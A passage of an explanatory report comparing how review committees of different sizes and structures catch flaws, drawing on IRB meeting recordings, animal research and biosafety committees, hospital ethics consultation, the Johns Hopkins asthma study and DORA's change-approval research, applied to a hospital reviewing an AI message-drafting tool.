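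It does so under a majority rule. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw. A committee of ten, which needs six objections to stop a proposal, catches the flaw 5% of the time. A panel of five needs three objections and catches it 16% of the time. If either of two such panels can stop the proposal, together they catch the flaw 30% of the time. The hospital could raise the catch rate to 62% by keeping the committee whole and lowering its threshold to three objections, and it would still stop only about 1% of harmless proposals.

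A lower threshold is less useful when colleagues talk people out of their objections before the vote, and separate panels have an advantage in that case. Suppose the committee of ten catches two-thirds of flaws, the share of English committees that discussed worsening infections or side effects. If the two panels' misses are independent, the pair will catch more flaws than the full committee as long as each panel catches more than about 42%.

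Nobody appears to have measured whether real panels of five are that good. The Lucent experiment gives some reason for doubt, because two separate pairs of code inspectors found no more defects than one team of four. The evidence for adding a second full committee is somewhat better. If the Health Research Authority had picked two of its 15 committees at random, there would have been a 90% chance that at least one had discussed worsening infections or side effects, compared with 67% for a single committee. But a second committee could require 36 reviewers instead of 18.

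Many separate committees can approve the same flawed proposal. Herzog describes a trial that gave premature babies different levels of oxygen. Twenty-three IRBs approved it, including those at Yale and Duke, but federal regulators later found that the consent forms did not make clear to parents that the study could harm their babies. If each board had independently had a 30% chance of objecting to the forms, the chance that none would object would have been less than one in 3,000. The boards may have relied on the same documents or assumptions. The case was controversial, so they may also have considered the point and disagreed with the regulators.

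A hospital that divides its committee should therefore give the panels different evidence. One panel could start by checking the claims in the vendor's documents, while the other tries the drafting tool on Spanish messages before reading anything from the vendor.

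## Recorded meetings of research ethics and animal research committees

Twenty-three IRBs approved the trial of oxygen levels for premature babies, but their approvals did not show whether the members had overlooked the weakness in the consent forms or had discussed and accepted it. Recordings can answer such questions, because researchers can transcribe a meeting and identify which topics came up, who raised them and what nobody mentioned.

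### What came up at 20 IRB meetings

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, recorded 20 IRB meetings at 10 leading US academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. The Common Rule is the main set of federal regulations on human research. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They read each application and noted which of seven Common Rule criteria mattered for the study but lacked an adequate answer in the application.
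2. They transcribed the discussion and coded it by topic. In UMass Medical School's *Topic Codes for IRB Meetings*, the project's coding scheme, a reviewer's remark that extra biopsies might add to a patient's risk is an example of biomedical side effects.
3. They checked whether the members had discussed each criterion from the first step.

| Criterion | Reviews that needed to discuss it | Reviews in which nobody did |
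|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| Protecting vulnerable groups | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Reducing risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |

The boards questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes to them in 88% of reviews. They also usually discussed how to reduce a study's risks. But in more than half of the reviews that called for it, nobody compared the risks with the likely benefits. A hospital committee with the same habits might ask for a better notice to patients and closer proofreading of the AI drafts, but never discuss whether the time saved is worth an occasional dangerous reply.

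Some members probably made the comparison silently, since anyone who votes to approve a study has presumably decided that it is worth the risk. But if members don't voice that judgement, their colleagues can't correct it.

Consent may attract so much attention because every member can understand the form and a suggested rewording is easy to write down. It did not necessarily take up most of the meeting, since a topic can come up in nearly every review but be discussed only briefly each time. According to an early poster from UMass Medical School on the same project, boards focused mostly on reducing risks and ensuring research quality, and spent less time than expected on the wording of consent forms.

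In the study, boards discussed protecting vulnerable groups in 87% of the reviews that called for it. But Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues (2016), in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, write that boards rarely did so, and cite the study as evidence of a deeply flawed system.

### Problems that applicants fix beforehand

A board may do much of its work before it meets. *Establishing the first institutional animal care and use committee in Egypt* reports that one or two committee members review each application in advance and help the researcher complete the form. Some American IRB chairs and reviewers also contact applicants beforehand. If the applicant fixes a problem at this stage, nobody needs to mention it at the meeting, and a recording won't include it.

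Lidz and colleagues partly answer this defence, because they counted a criterion only if the application had not dealt with it adequately. If a researcher had already included an adequate safety plan, the board's failure to discuss safety would not have counted against it. The count could still be unfair to a board whose chair had settled an issue by telephone, or whose members knew the field well enough to see that a brief answer was adequate.

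The count also leaves out problems that applicants fixed because they expected questions. If a department tests its Spanish drafts because the committee always asks about them, the committee has prevented a miss, even if the meeting lasts five minutes. Rosenfeld (2020) argues in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that researchers can't easily find a comparison group that took part in unreviewed research, and that a study of one board's decisions would greatly underestimate the lasting effect of having boards at all.

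Rosenfeld also argues that a lack of discussion may simply mean that a proposal was straightforward. That is plausible for many studies, but less so for those where the researchers had found a gap in the application. His more serious objection is that boards judged on whether they mention each criterion may start to treat the criteria as a checklist, without thinking much about any of them.

In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz called the members' discussions thoughtful and serious but added, "They just sometimes don't cover everything." He suggested that staff could check privacy protections against a carefully designed list, which would leave the board more time for safety and risk. Hospital staff could check an AI vendor's data security documents in the same way.

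### Who reads the application and who speaks

Large committees often divide the reading. Northwestern University's *IRB Membership and Operations Brown Bag* (2025) describes a board that assigns each new project to two reviewers. The University of Florida's board uses a lead reviewer and two secondary reviewers. Its chair says in Relias Media's *Meeting Management ABCs from an Expert IRB Chair* that most IRBs have a similar system, but the National Academies describe an older survey in which only half of the boards had one.

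Boards differ in how much they expect members to read when they are not the assigned reviewers. At Mid Michigan College, the assigned reviewers receive the complete documents and the other members review only a summary. Under Brigham Young University's *IRB Member Review Responsibilities and Guidance*, every member who attends a meeting should have read and made notes on every study. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) describes a Thai ethics committee whose practice falls between these two. It has two panels, one with 16 members and one with 12. Everyone receives the protocol and a checklist, while two or three primary reviewers go through the protocol in detail with a longer checklist.

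In *The silent majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied IRB meetings at eight large academic medical centres and found that chairs and assigned primary reviewers contributed substantially to the discussions, while other members contributed little. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members on what makes a good research ethics review*, several committee members also mention the chair's influence and the lead reviewers' role in steering the discussion.

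A committee's effective size can therefore be much smaller than its membership. Suppose a committee of fifteen assigns the drafting tool to three members, who each have a 30% chance of noticing its flaw. The other twelve skim a summary, which gives each a 5% chance. If all fifteen judge independently and report what they notice, the committee catches the flaw 81% of the time, slightly less often than five careful readers would. Fifteen careful readers would catch it more than 99% of the time.

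Candilis and colleagues note that some surveys found an average IRB size of 15 or more members, and suggest that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. But they measured how much people spoke, which is a poor guide to the value of a rare contribution. According to the UMass poster, members other than the chair and the assigned reviewers joined in only under unusual circumstances. Counting remarks would make a pharmacist look almost useless if she said nothing for eleven months and then spotted a dangerous prescription.

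Silent members also give the chair a wider choice of reviewers. Northwestern tries to match each study with reviewers who know the subject, but the match is often imperfect. A larger board is more likely to include someone who understands how clinical language gets mistranslated, but this helps only if the chair knows about that expertise and assigns the tool to that person. This suggests that a hospital should keep a large pool of reviewers and choose a few for each tool, with the rest free to read the application and object.

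Members who stay silent rarely vote against the others. Laura Stark, who observed IRB meetings for a book, told Inside Higher Ed that the meetings are all about persuading colleagues and that nearly all votes are unanimous. The sharpest dissent she observed was an abstention. Stark also found that members judge new proposals by recalling earlier cases at their own institution. This could cause problems for an AI committee, which may have few earlier cases and may treat a drafting tool like the last office software it approved.

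### Community members and scientific experts

Members from outside the institution do speak at meetings, but how much they take part varies with their role in the review. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, observed 17 meetings that included community members, and interviewed 15 of these members along with 152 other members and staff. Community members seldom acted as primary reviewers and were hesitant to do so. As second or third reviewers, they took less part than their colleagues. But when they had no assignment, they played a markedly greater role, and they talked more than others about what the consent form told participants.

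They also paid more attention to confidentiality when reviewing applications, which is useful on boards that skipped privacy in a quarter of the reviews that needed it. However, they offered a nonscientist's view of the study more than the views of any particular community, so a hospital with one patient representative may still not have heard from, for example, its Spanish-speaking patients.

Many nonscientist members see reviewing the consent form as their main job. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey that 25 of 28 nonscientist members answered, nearly three-quarters named it as their primary duty. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025), which covered 38 studies from around the world, also found that lay members mostly concentrated on the form and relied heavily on the scientific members for the rest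 of the protocol. Several studies also found that physicians and scientists dominated the discussion.

This division of labour weakens the case for a mixed committee. If the patient representative checks the wording of the notice and trusts the physicians about everything else, the committee will still miss what the physicians miss. The way lay members see their position may be part of the problem. One study in the review found that nonscientist board members thought of themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their community. A hospital might get more from a patient representative by asking a question the representative is well placed to answer, such as whether a worried parent would understand the tool's reply about a child's fever.

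Some institutions choose retired doctors or scientists, or people with close ties to the university, as lay members. In Sweden, local political parties and animal welfare organisations choose the laypeople on animal ethics committees, according to *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement*, a report on an international forum. Forum participants wanted more community members so that a lone representative would not face a majority of academics, but one participant warned that greater numbers do not guarantee diverse views.

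Boards in the studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed generally thought they had enough scientific expertise, but several studies found problems with newer or more complex subjects, including data science. The review cites a suggestion that consulting outside experts may help more than having a large membership if some members don't take part in discussions. The Thai committee has a large membership and also brings in outside reviewers for about four studies a month. The review also reports that board members valued having a bioethicist, partly because the bioethicist noticed points that others had missed.

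Most of this evidence comes from what people report about meetings, since 19 of the 38 studies were surveys and 13 were interview studies. Members may misjudge who dominated a discussion, especially if they did so themselves. The literature search ended in February 2022, so the review is less recent than its publication date suggests.

### What animal research committees discuss

Animal research committees also spend little time on whether a study is worth doing. *Tough decisions about protocol review* (2017), a report on a conference panel, summarises a study that counted how often members raised each topic. The figures imply that the study covered about 87 protocols. On average, members raised pain and distress 9.4 times per protocol, the procedures 8.9 times and the completeness of the form 6.4 times. They asked only about once per protocol whether the aims of the research justified using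 animals. They raised the scientific or clinical benefit of the research 0.5 times and alternatives to live animals 0.3 times.

Members mentioned alternatives 29 times in all, so at least two-thirds of the discussions never mentioned them. US rules require applicants to address alternatives in writing, and some may have done this well enough that nobody needed to ask. The counts do not separate those applications from the rest, a distinction Lidz and colleagues made for IRBs.

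The conference report suggests that this pattern arises because members can check statistics or the choice of anaesthetic fairly objectively, but have to use judgement to assess the value of a study. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 papers from several countries and also found shortcomings in how committees weighed harms against benefits and assessed ways to replace animals, use fewer or treat them better.

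Members' professions made surprisingly little difference to the topics they raised. Scientists, veterinarians and outside members raised the five most common topics in nearly the same order of frequency, and likewise the four least common. The report takes this as a sign that the committees were thinking alike. That may go too far, because a protocol involving major surgery would lead almost anyone to ask about pain, and a veterinarian and an outsider can ask very different questions about it. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that nonscientists will reliably raise the questions about value that scientists neglect.

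What the first speaker says may matter more. The report describes unpublished data from a study by Silverman and colleagues, in which members were more likely to raise a topic if an assigned reviewer or veterinarian had mentioned it when introducing the protocol. The association was strongest for the difficult topics that committees seldom discussed. Perhaps members are reluctant to be the first to ask whether a colleague's research is worthwhile, but will join in once somebody has. Some protocols may also have had weaknesses so obvious that several people noticed them independently.

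If reluctance is the reason, the chair of a hospital committee could address it by requiring whoever presents an AI tool to start with the strongest reason not to use it. This would take a minute or two per tool, but it could become a ritual that everyone ignores.

### One designated reviewer or the whole committee

A designated member of an animal research committee can review a protocol without a meeting, unless a member asks for a full review. The designated member may approve the protocol, require changes or send it to the full committee.

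The conference panel discussed an imaginary university that used designated review for every new protocol and three-year renewal unless a member objected. Some in the audience thought the committee would lose its purpose if only one or two people read the application thoroughly. Others thought designated review was unlikely to match the diversity and detail of a full meeting but could still be good if run well. The federal officials on the panel considered designated review acceptable and also saw value in having more people contribute. They thought its quality depended on details such as whether the chair picks reviewers for their knowledge, whether the same people review everything and how nonscientists get their concerns heard.

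The panel gave informed opinions but no count of what each type of review finds. The published results of the HIV prevention study at 15 sites don't show this either. Full meetings let members respond to one another, but a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will read the protocol can't rely on others to do the work.

The chance of catching a flaw depends largely on whether the other members use their right to call a meeting. The rules require that all members have access to the protocol, but give no criteria for when to ask for a full review. Suppose the designated reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw. If nine other members also skim the protocol, and each has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw and calling a meeting, the chance that somebody notices rises from 30% to 56%.

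A hospital that sends low-risk AI tools to one reviewer could therefore circulate a one-page description of each tool and ask every committee member to reply "no concerns" or "discuss". A reply is better evidence of attention than silence, although a member can still reply without reading the description. The hospital could also send a random sample of these tools to the full committee after the reviewer has finished, to see whether the committee finds anything the reviewer missed. This would provide the direct comparison that the panel lacked, at least for that hospital.

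### What researchers have measured

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 studies of research ethics review published between 1979 and 2014. About 53% dealt with review boards' structures and procedures, and 28% with how long reviews took. Most used surveys or administrative records, and only 12 used participant observation. Only seven studied research participants, whom the boards exist to protect.

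None of the 198 studies was a controlled trial of a review procedure. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of decisions, but none gave an explicit working definition of either. The review covered only work in English and may have missed some social science research, so its totals are incomplete. Even so, researchers had evidently learned far more about how boards worked than about whether they prevented harm.

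In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office called for better ways to assess IRBs, and federal agencies convened experts in response. The summary of their webinar, HHS's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, states that there are still no validated performance measures for protecting human subjects. Tumilty and colleagues also found few studies of how a board's membership affects its decisions.

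Following approved studies to see what went wrong would help, but it can be hard to arrange. Nicholls and colleagues describe a team that had trouble getting ethics approval to do this because it did not plan to ask the trials' researchers for consent to read their applications. A hospital could more easily follow its own AI tools, since it already holds the applications, minutes and incident reports. If it also recorded its committee's meetings, it could check after a harmful reply from a tool whether anyone had raised the danger and what the others did about it.

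## Hospital ethics committees and laboratory biosafety committees

US hospitals can ask one consultant, a small team or the full ethics committee for advice on a difficult ethical case, such as when a family wants to continue life support that the clinicians think is futile.

### One consultant, a small team or the full committee

Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and compared the answers with a national survey from 1999–2000. Each hospital named the model it generally used:

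| Usual model | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 9% | 18.6% |
| Small team | 68% | 65.1% |
| Full committee | 23% | 16.3% |

The share of hospitals relying on one consultant doubled. The share using small teams fell slightly, which could be due to chance. Many hospitals mix these models, and the median number of people working on a case was four in both surveys.

Large hospitals use single consultants much more than small ones do. In hospitals with at least 500 beds, single consultants handled about 40% of cases and full committees about 9%. In hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, the figures were 19% and 27%. Workload probably explains much of this difference. The median was one case a year in the smallest hospitals and 32 in the largest, and few full committees could hold an urgent meeting every eleven days.

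The estimated number of cases nationally rose from 35,000 to 68,000 a year between the surveys, while the number of people handling them fell from 29,000 to 27,000. Fox and colleagues think this change is related to the growth of individual consulting.

The main argument for a single consultant is speed. One person can reach the ward within hours, talk to the family in private and return the next day, but the advice depends on that person's knowledge and values. A full committee brings in more professions and can correct one member's eccentric view, but it is slow to assemble, and a grieving family may find a room of fifteen strangers intimidating. A small team is a compromise between a single consultant and a full committee.

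The models may differ less in practice than their names suggest, since a team can send one member to meet the family and a lone consultant can call a colleague. In *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Orr and Shelton (2009) describe how a single consultant works with the clinicians, and say that a subcommittee of three or four could follow a similar process.

### Evidence on whether the advice helps

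In the best-known experiment in this field, published in 2003, Schneiderman and colleagues tested whether offering ethics consultation helps. They took 551 intensive care patients at seven US hospitals whose treatment had led to a conflict over values, and randomly chose which of them to offer a consultation. Similar numbers of patients died in the two groups. Among those who died, patients offered a consultation spent about three fewer days in hospital.

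This suggests that consultation helped families and clinicians stop treatment that was only prolonging death, without causing the deaths of patients who could have recovered. But the trial compared consultation with ordinary care, so it can't show whether one consultant, a team of four or a committee of fifteen gives better advice. Testing that would require randomly assigning similar cases to groups of different sizes.

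Comparing hospitals that use different consultation models would be misleading. Those that rely most on single consultants are mainly large teaching hospitals, which also have more staff with advanced training in bioethics. If their patients did better, the training or the hospitals' other resources might be the reason.

Several studies in *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of reported outcomes, surveyed staff at a single institution about the service. In one, at a hospital in Nashville, 37 of the 88 evaluations came from the ethicists' side, so much of the evidence about the advice came from the people who gave it. Clinicians can also be satisfied with bad advice if it settles an unpleasant dispute.

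In the later survey, only 19% of hospitals had a formal process for evaluating their ethics consultations, down from 28% in the earlier one. A quarter of those hospitals relied entirely on the team or committee reviewing its own past cases. Many hospitals have therefore moved to single consultants without measuring whether the advice got better or worse.

The argument for speed applies to AI mostly after approval. Suppose a nurse discovers on a Friday night that the drafting tool has dropped a drug warning from several Spanish replies. A committee that meets once a month can't help in time, but two or three people on call could switch off the Spanish drafts within an hour. They would need the authority to do so, whereas ethics consultants usually only advise. If they are wrong, clinicians will have written their own replies for a few days. The full committee could later decide whether to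 turn the Spanish drafts back on, when it has more evidence and more time.

In every hospital that answered Fox and colleagues' questions, anyone involved in a case could request an ethics consultation, and only 2.4% of the hospitals required the attending physician's permission. A hospital could similarly let a nurse request a review of an AI tool without permission from the department that wanted it.

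### Biosafety committees that rarely met

A consultation service that nobody calls may do little harm, but an inactive committee is more dangerous when the law or a funder requires its approval, because outsiders assume that somebody has checked the work.

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a group that monitored research on biological weapons, asked 390 US biosafety committees for their minutes, which NIH required them to give the public on request. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many institutions refused and that some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, then a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

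Hammond was a campaigner who told Congress in 2007, in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, that the number of laboratories handling such agents had grown unsafely and that secrecy made the risks worse. But other researchers found similar problems when they surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many broke the rules by approving research without involving the full committee. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that the relevant experiments reached the committee. The true picture may have been worse, since inactive committees are unlikely to answer a survey.

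Virginia Tech shows how a weak committee can recover. Around 2007, NIH decided that the university's committee was not working properly and made its members review all the relevant research again. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who had recently joined and later became chair, told Undark that researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". As chair, Adelman sent each 50-to-100-page application to members who knew the subject, or asked someone at another institution if no member did.

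Adelman also needed senior colleagues' approval for tenure at the time, and sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work was not safe enough. An any-objection rule lets a junior member stop a project but does not protect them from the consequences of doing so. Adelman thought such committees could work with a committed chair and strong support from the university. On a hospital's AI committee, a junior data analyst who objects to the chief physician's favourite tool would need the same support.

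Undark's reporter later watched three biosafety committees in New York and saw lively discussions. At Columbia University, a community member with experience in clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep the two from mixing. An outsider can raise a technical danger, although this one knew far more about research than most patients or neighbours would. The committees knew a reporter was watching, so they may have behaved better than usual.

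Some institutions now hire companies to run their biosafety committees. Undark found that three companies ran more than 1,000 of these committees between them. One of them, Advarra, put the same core experts on hundreds of committees and added local community members, sometimes at short notice. It aimed to review a proposal within six business days. These experts see many more proposals than a university's volunteers do, so they probably learn faster. But if one of them misunderstands a new technique, the mistake could affect hundreds of sites. Hospitals would run a similar risk if they all hired the same firm to review their AI tools.

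To check whether its AI committee is active or exists in name only, a hospital can compare the tools staff use with the tools the committee has reviewed. The comparison would also reveal tools that departments never submitted. It would not show whether the reviews were any good, so the hospital should also look at how often the committee asked for evidence or changed a plan.

### Making biosafety records public

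The records were still hard to get seventeen years after Hammond's letters. In 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for the minutes of their biosafety committees. None had supplied any after six weeks, and one took nearly five months to say its minutes were ready. An NIH official told Undark that the agency did not audit committees to see whether they were functioning.

NIH has since made its rules on openness stricter. The *Implementation Update* (2025) requires institutions to post the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting on or after June 1, 2025, as soon as the committee has approved them. Institutions can still remove information that the rules allow them to withhold. NIH also began publishing the name and role of every committee member. People no longer have to write to an institution and wait for a reply to find out whether its committee meets.

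Biosafety professionals told Undark that publishing minutes can reveal where dangerous organisms are kept or expose researchers to harassment. Members who know that the public will read the minutes might also save their frankest doubts for a telephone call, which would keep those doubts out of the record and make the meeting less useful.

The replacement policy that NIH proposed in August 2026 would go further. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) says that institutions would have to use a standard template for minutes and post accident reports on a public website, including reports of minor accidents that they would not have to send to NIH. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH plans for the policy to take effect six months after it publishes the final version.

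Under the draft, one or a few members could approve some experiments for the whole committee, including work with well-studied cell lines and with unmodified organisms in Risk Group 2, which can cause human disease but rarely serious disease. Many committees in the earlier surveys were already taking similar shortcuts against the rules. Allowing these shortcuts for safer experiments could give the full committee more time for dangerous ones, but only if someone checks that experiments are in the right class. A hospital that sorts AI tools into tiers also needs someone to check that each tool is in the right tier.

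### The asthma study at Johns Hopkins

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at the Johns Hopkins Asthma and Allergy Center in Baltimore, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug that interferes with the nerves to the lungs and can mimic a mild asthma attack. She became seriously ill within a day and died within a month. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that doctors used the drug to treat high blood pressure in the 1950s, but the FDA withdrew its approval in 1972 and had never approved it for inhalation.

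The IRB at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had approved the study. An inspection record from the FDA (2001) shows how the board divided its work:

1. Under the written procedure, every member received the application and could send in comments.
2. Once most members had commented, a small executive subcommittee reviewed the study.
3. If members had raised significant questions, the chair or a delegate was supposed to send them to the researcher before the full board met.
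4. In practice, the full board then approved all the studies that the subcommittee had cleared in a single vote at the end of the meeting.

This arrangement, in which every member reads, a few examine the details and the whole board decides, broke down at several points for the asthma study. Six members noted that they had never received the consent form. Two asked in writing whether the study needed an investigational new drug application, which researchers file with the FDA before they test an unapproved drug on people. Another asked how the researchers had chosen the dose, and a member of the subcommittee asked how old the drug was and whether it was still at full strength. The inspectors found no record that anyone had sent these questions to the researcher in writing.

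So several members had noticed that something about the drug needed explaining, but the board still missed the danger. More members would not have solved this problem. In the earlier example, a committee of twelve noticed a flaw 99% of the time and a panel of four 76%. If the committee follows up only half the flaws its members report, it catches only 49% of flaws, well below the panel's rate.

It is less certain that answers to these questions would have saved Roche, because none of the questions in the inspection record mentions lung damage. *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001) explains that the researcher and the board both believed no application was necessary, partly because the study examined normal physiology and did not test a treatment. The researcher might have satisfied the members with this answer. Even so, a serious discussion of the dose and the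 drug's age could have led someone to ask what was known about inhaling it.

Nobody on the board had obtained the published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage. The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), the federal agency that oversees IRBs, wrote that the board would have found them through routine database and internet searches, or in recent textbooks on lung disease. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* suggests they were harder to find, since the researcher searched PubMed, a medical database, and consulted one current textbook, and neither raised any concern. On either account, if the board's members all relied on the researcher's search, they all missed whatever it missed. One member who searched the literature independently might have helped more than ten others who read the same application.

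The board had also not asked for enough evidence about the drug's source, its purity, or the safety of inhaling it. The board did not know that the researchers had bought a laboratory chemical labeled as not for use as a drug. The consent form called it a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage.

A better first review would still have left some dangers. The researchers later changed the drug's preparation and delivery without the board's approval. They also failed to report promptly that the first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, and they gave the drug to others before the symptoms cleared. A hospital's AI committee would face similar dangers if a department changed the drafting tool's instructions after approval or dismissed its first strange replies as a glitch.

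### Delegation without discussion

The federal investigators found that most new studies at the Johns Hopkins boards they examined, like the asthma study, were not individually presented or discussed at a full meeting. The minutes of one Bayview meeting in January 2000 record a single vote to approve 41 items, including new studies, renewals and amendments. Discussing each for ten minutes would have taken nearly seven hours, which helps explain why the board delegated. The investigators also thought that the medical school's two boards had too much research to review.

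The Office for Human Research Protections objected because the executive subcommittee's work had replaced the full board's review of most studies that legally required one, not because it opposed such subcommittees in general. The office explained that it could not detect this from the hospital's written policies or an earlier report. It found the problem through a three-day visit that included interviews, a search of the files and recordings of recent meetings. Minutes were of limited help, because the medical school's boards had none for 18 of their last 21 meetings. At Bayview, the FDA found that the minutes of the January 2000 meeting described a discussion and abstentions that were missing from the audio recording. Published minutes could therefore also give a false impression of a biosafety or AI committee.

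On July 19, 2001, the federal government suspended Johns Hopkins's federally funded research on people. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that this affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants. Three days later, the government let studies resume if a full review board had properly discussed and approved them within the past year, or if they qualified for expedited review. Other studies had to wait until a full board met to discuss and vote on them individually, although existing participants could continue if that was in their best interests. Johns Hopkins planned to add a fourth board and train all members, and the government required monthly progress reports.

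Full meetings did not immediately produce good reviews. In October the Office for Human Research Protections praised the Bayview board's recent work but criticised the medical school's boards. Their chairs dominated many discussions. One board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist in the room, even though the chair said, "I wish we had an oncologist here." Another member thought a consent form was inaccurate but that fixing it was not worth delaying the study. A researcher who was not a board member added a study to the agenda, and the board approved it even though the researcher was apparently the only person who had read the documents.

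The boards were probably in a hurry. The October letter mentions meetings on eight of the eleven days from July 21 to July 31, while the boards worked through hundreds of suspended studies. Under that pressure, a full board with the wrong members or no documents can do worse than a prepared panel of three.

A hospital can still use a small group to prepare its AI reviews, and even approve simple tools in a batch, if any member can first take a tool off the list for discussion. Each written concern should get a written answer that goes to the whole committee. That would let the member who asked about Spanish drafts object if the answer was only that the vendor had tested the tool in English.

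If a hospital discovers that its committee has approved 40 tools without discussing them, it could first review the tools that can injure patients most quickly, suspend the use of any tool that lacks basic safety evidence, and review the rest once the right specialist is available. It should not rush all 40 through new meetings in a fortnight.

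## Change advisory boards in software and banking

Organisations that run large computer systems usually record each change they make and whether it caused a problem, so researchers can compare approval methods by how often changes fail. They have rarely managed a similar comparison for ethics or biosafety committees. The main evidence comes from a survey of software professionals and a UK regulator's review of about a million changes at financial firms. Both cast doubt on the change advisory board (CAB), but neither compares boards of different sizes.

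### From request to rollback

Suppose a hospital wants to upgrade the database that supplies medication lists to its drafting tool. With a typical board, the upgrade goes through five steps:

1. The database team submits a change request, which gives the date, the systems that depend on the database, the test results and a plan for undoing the upgrade.
2. A change manager rates the risk. Routine changes with a good record ("standard" changes) usually need no discussion, and major changes go to the board. Emergency changes, such as a repair to a system that is already down, get a quick review by a few people.
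3. The board meets, often weekly. Members might ask whether the pharmacy knows about the upgrade, or whether another team plans to work on the same servers that night.
4. The board recommends approval, a new date, more tests or refusal, and a manager decides.
5. The team makes the change and checks that everything works. If something breaks, the team follows its rollback plan and restores the old version.

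### A colleague and automated tests

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that studies how organisations build and run software, recommends a lighter process. A colleague on the same team reads the new code before it joins the main version, which still satisfies a common regulatory rule that nobody may approve their own change. Automated tests run on every change, and monitoring software alerts the team to problems in the live system. Teams can also set automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise storage costs above a certain amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

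DORA argues that board members are often too far from a change to understand its effects, and recommends review by teammates and automated tests instead. The code inspections at Lucent, where four reviewers did no better than two, fit this recommendation fairly well. But teammates share deadlines and assumptions and may know nothing about other teams' plans, and automated tests, like checklists, cover only the faults somebody thought of. DORA would keep boards to coordinate teams and to make business decisions, such as whether an earlier launch justifies more risk.

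### The 2019 survey

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) reports a survey of almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. Half worked in North America, 38% in the technology industry and 12% in financial services. DORA sorted them into four groups by how quickly and reliably their organisations released software. These are the typical answers in the top and bottom groups:

| Measure | Elite performers | Low performers |
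|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day | Once every one to six months |
| Time from finished code to live use | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that fail | 0–15% | 46–60% |

In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA counted boards and senior managers together, so the survey can't show whether a board of twelve does better or worse than one manager.

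Two of the four measures record speed, and waiting for a meeting slows any change down. For a deployment review, the share of changes that fail matters more. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It also writes that its earlier research found heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Taken literally, this means that heavy approval was associated with fewer failures, but it is probably a slip, since the rest of the passage argues the opposite.

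*Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on the same research programme, found no correlation between outside approval and failures. Johnston (2021), whose company sells an alternative to boards, quotes the book's conclusion in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*: such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". The book's reasoning is that outside approval takes time without making systems more stable, so the conclusion depends on how much the delay matters. A week's delay can be serious for an online shop fixing its checkout page, but a hospital can usually wait a week for a drafting tool.

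DORA also found that extra approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases, and that these failed more often. Part of the higher failure rate follows from release size alone. If each small change has a 2% chance of introducing a fault, a release that combines 20 of them has a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98^20). Releasing the 20 changes separately would give the same expected number of faults, but when a combined release fails, the team has to work out which change caused the failure or undo all 20.

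### Whether boards cause the failures

DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, failed releases lead organisations to set up change advisory boards, and a survey would find a correlation between the two even if the boards did no harm.

Fragile systems could produce the same pattern even if boards had no effect. Suppose half of all organisations have fragile systems, and 21% of these are low performers, compared with 3% of the rest. Suppose also that 80% of the fragile group have a board, compared with 20% of the others. Then 17.4% of organisations with a board are low performers, against 6.6% of those without one, which is the same ratio of 2.6 as in the survey.

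These numbers are invented, except for the overall share of low performers, which matches DORA's 12%. But the explanation is plausible. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and thought the likely reasons included heavy controls and systems whose parts depend closely on each other. In such a system, a small change can break something far away, which gives managers a good reason to want a board.

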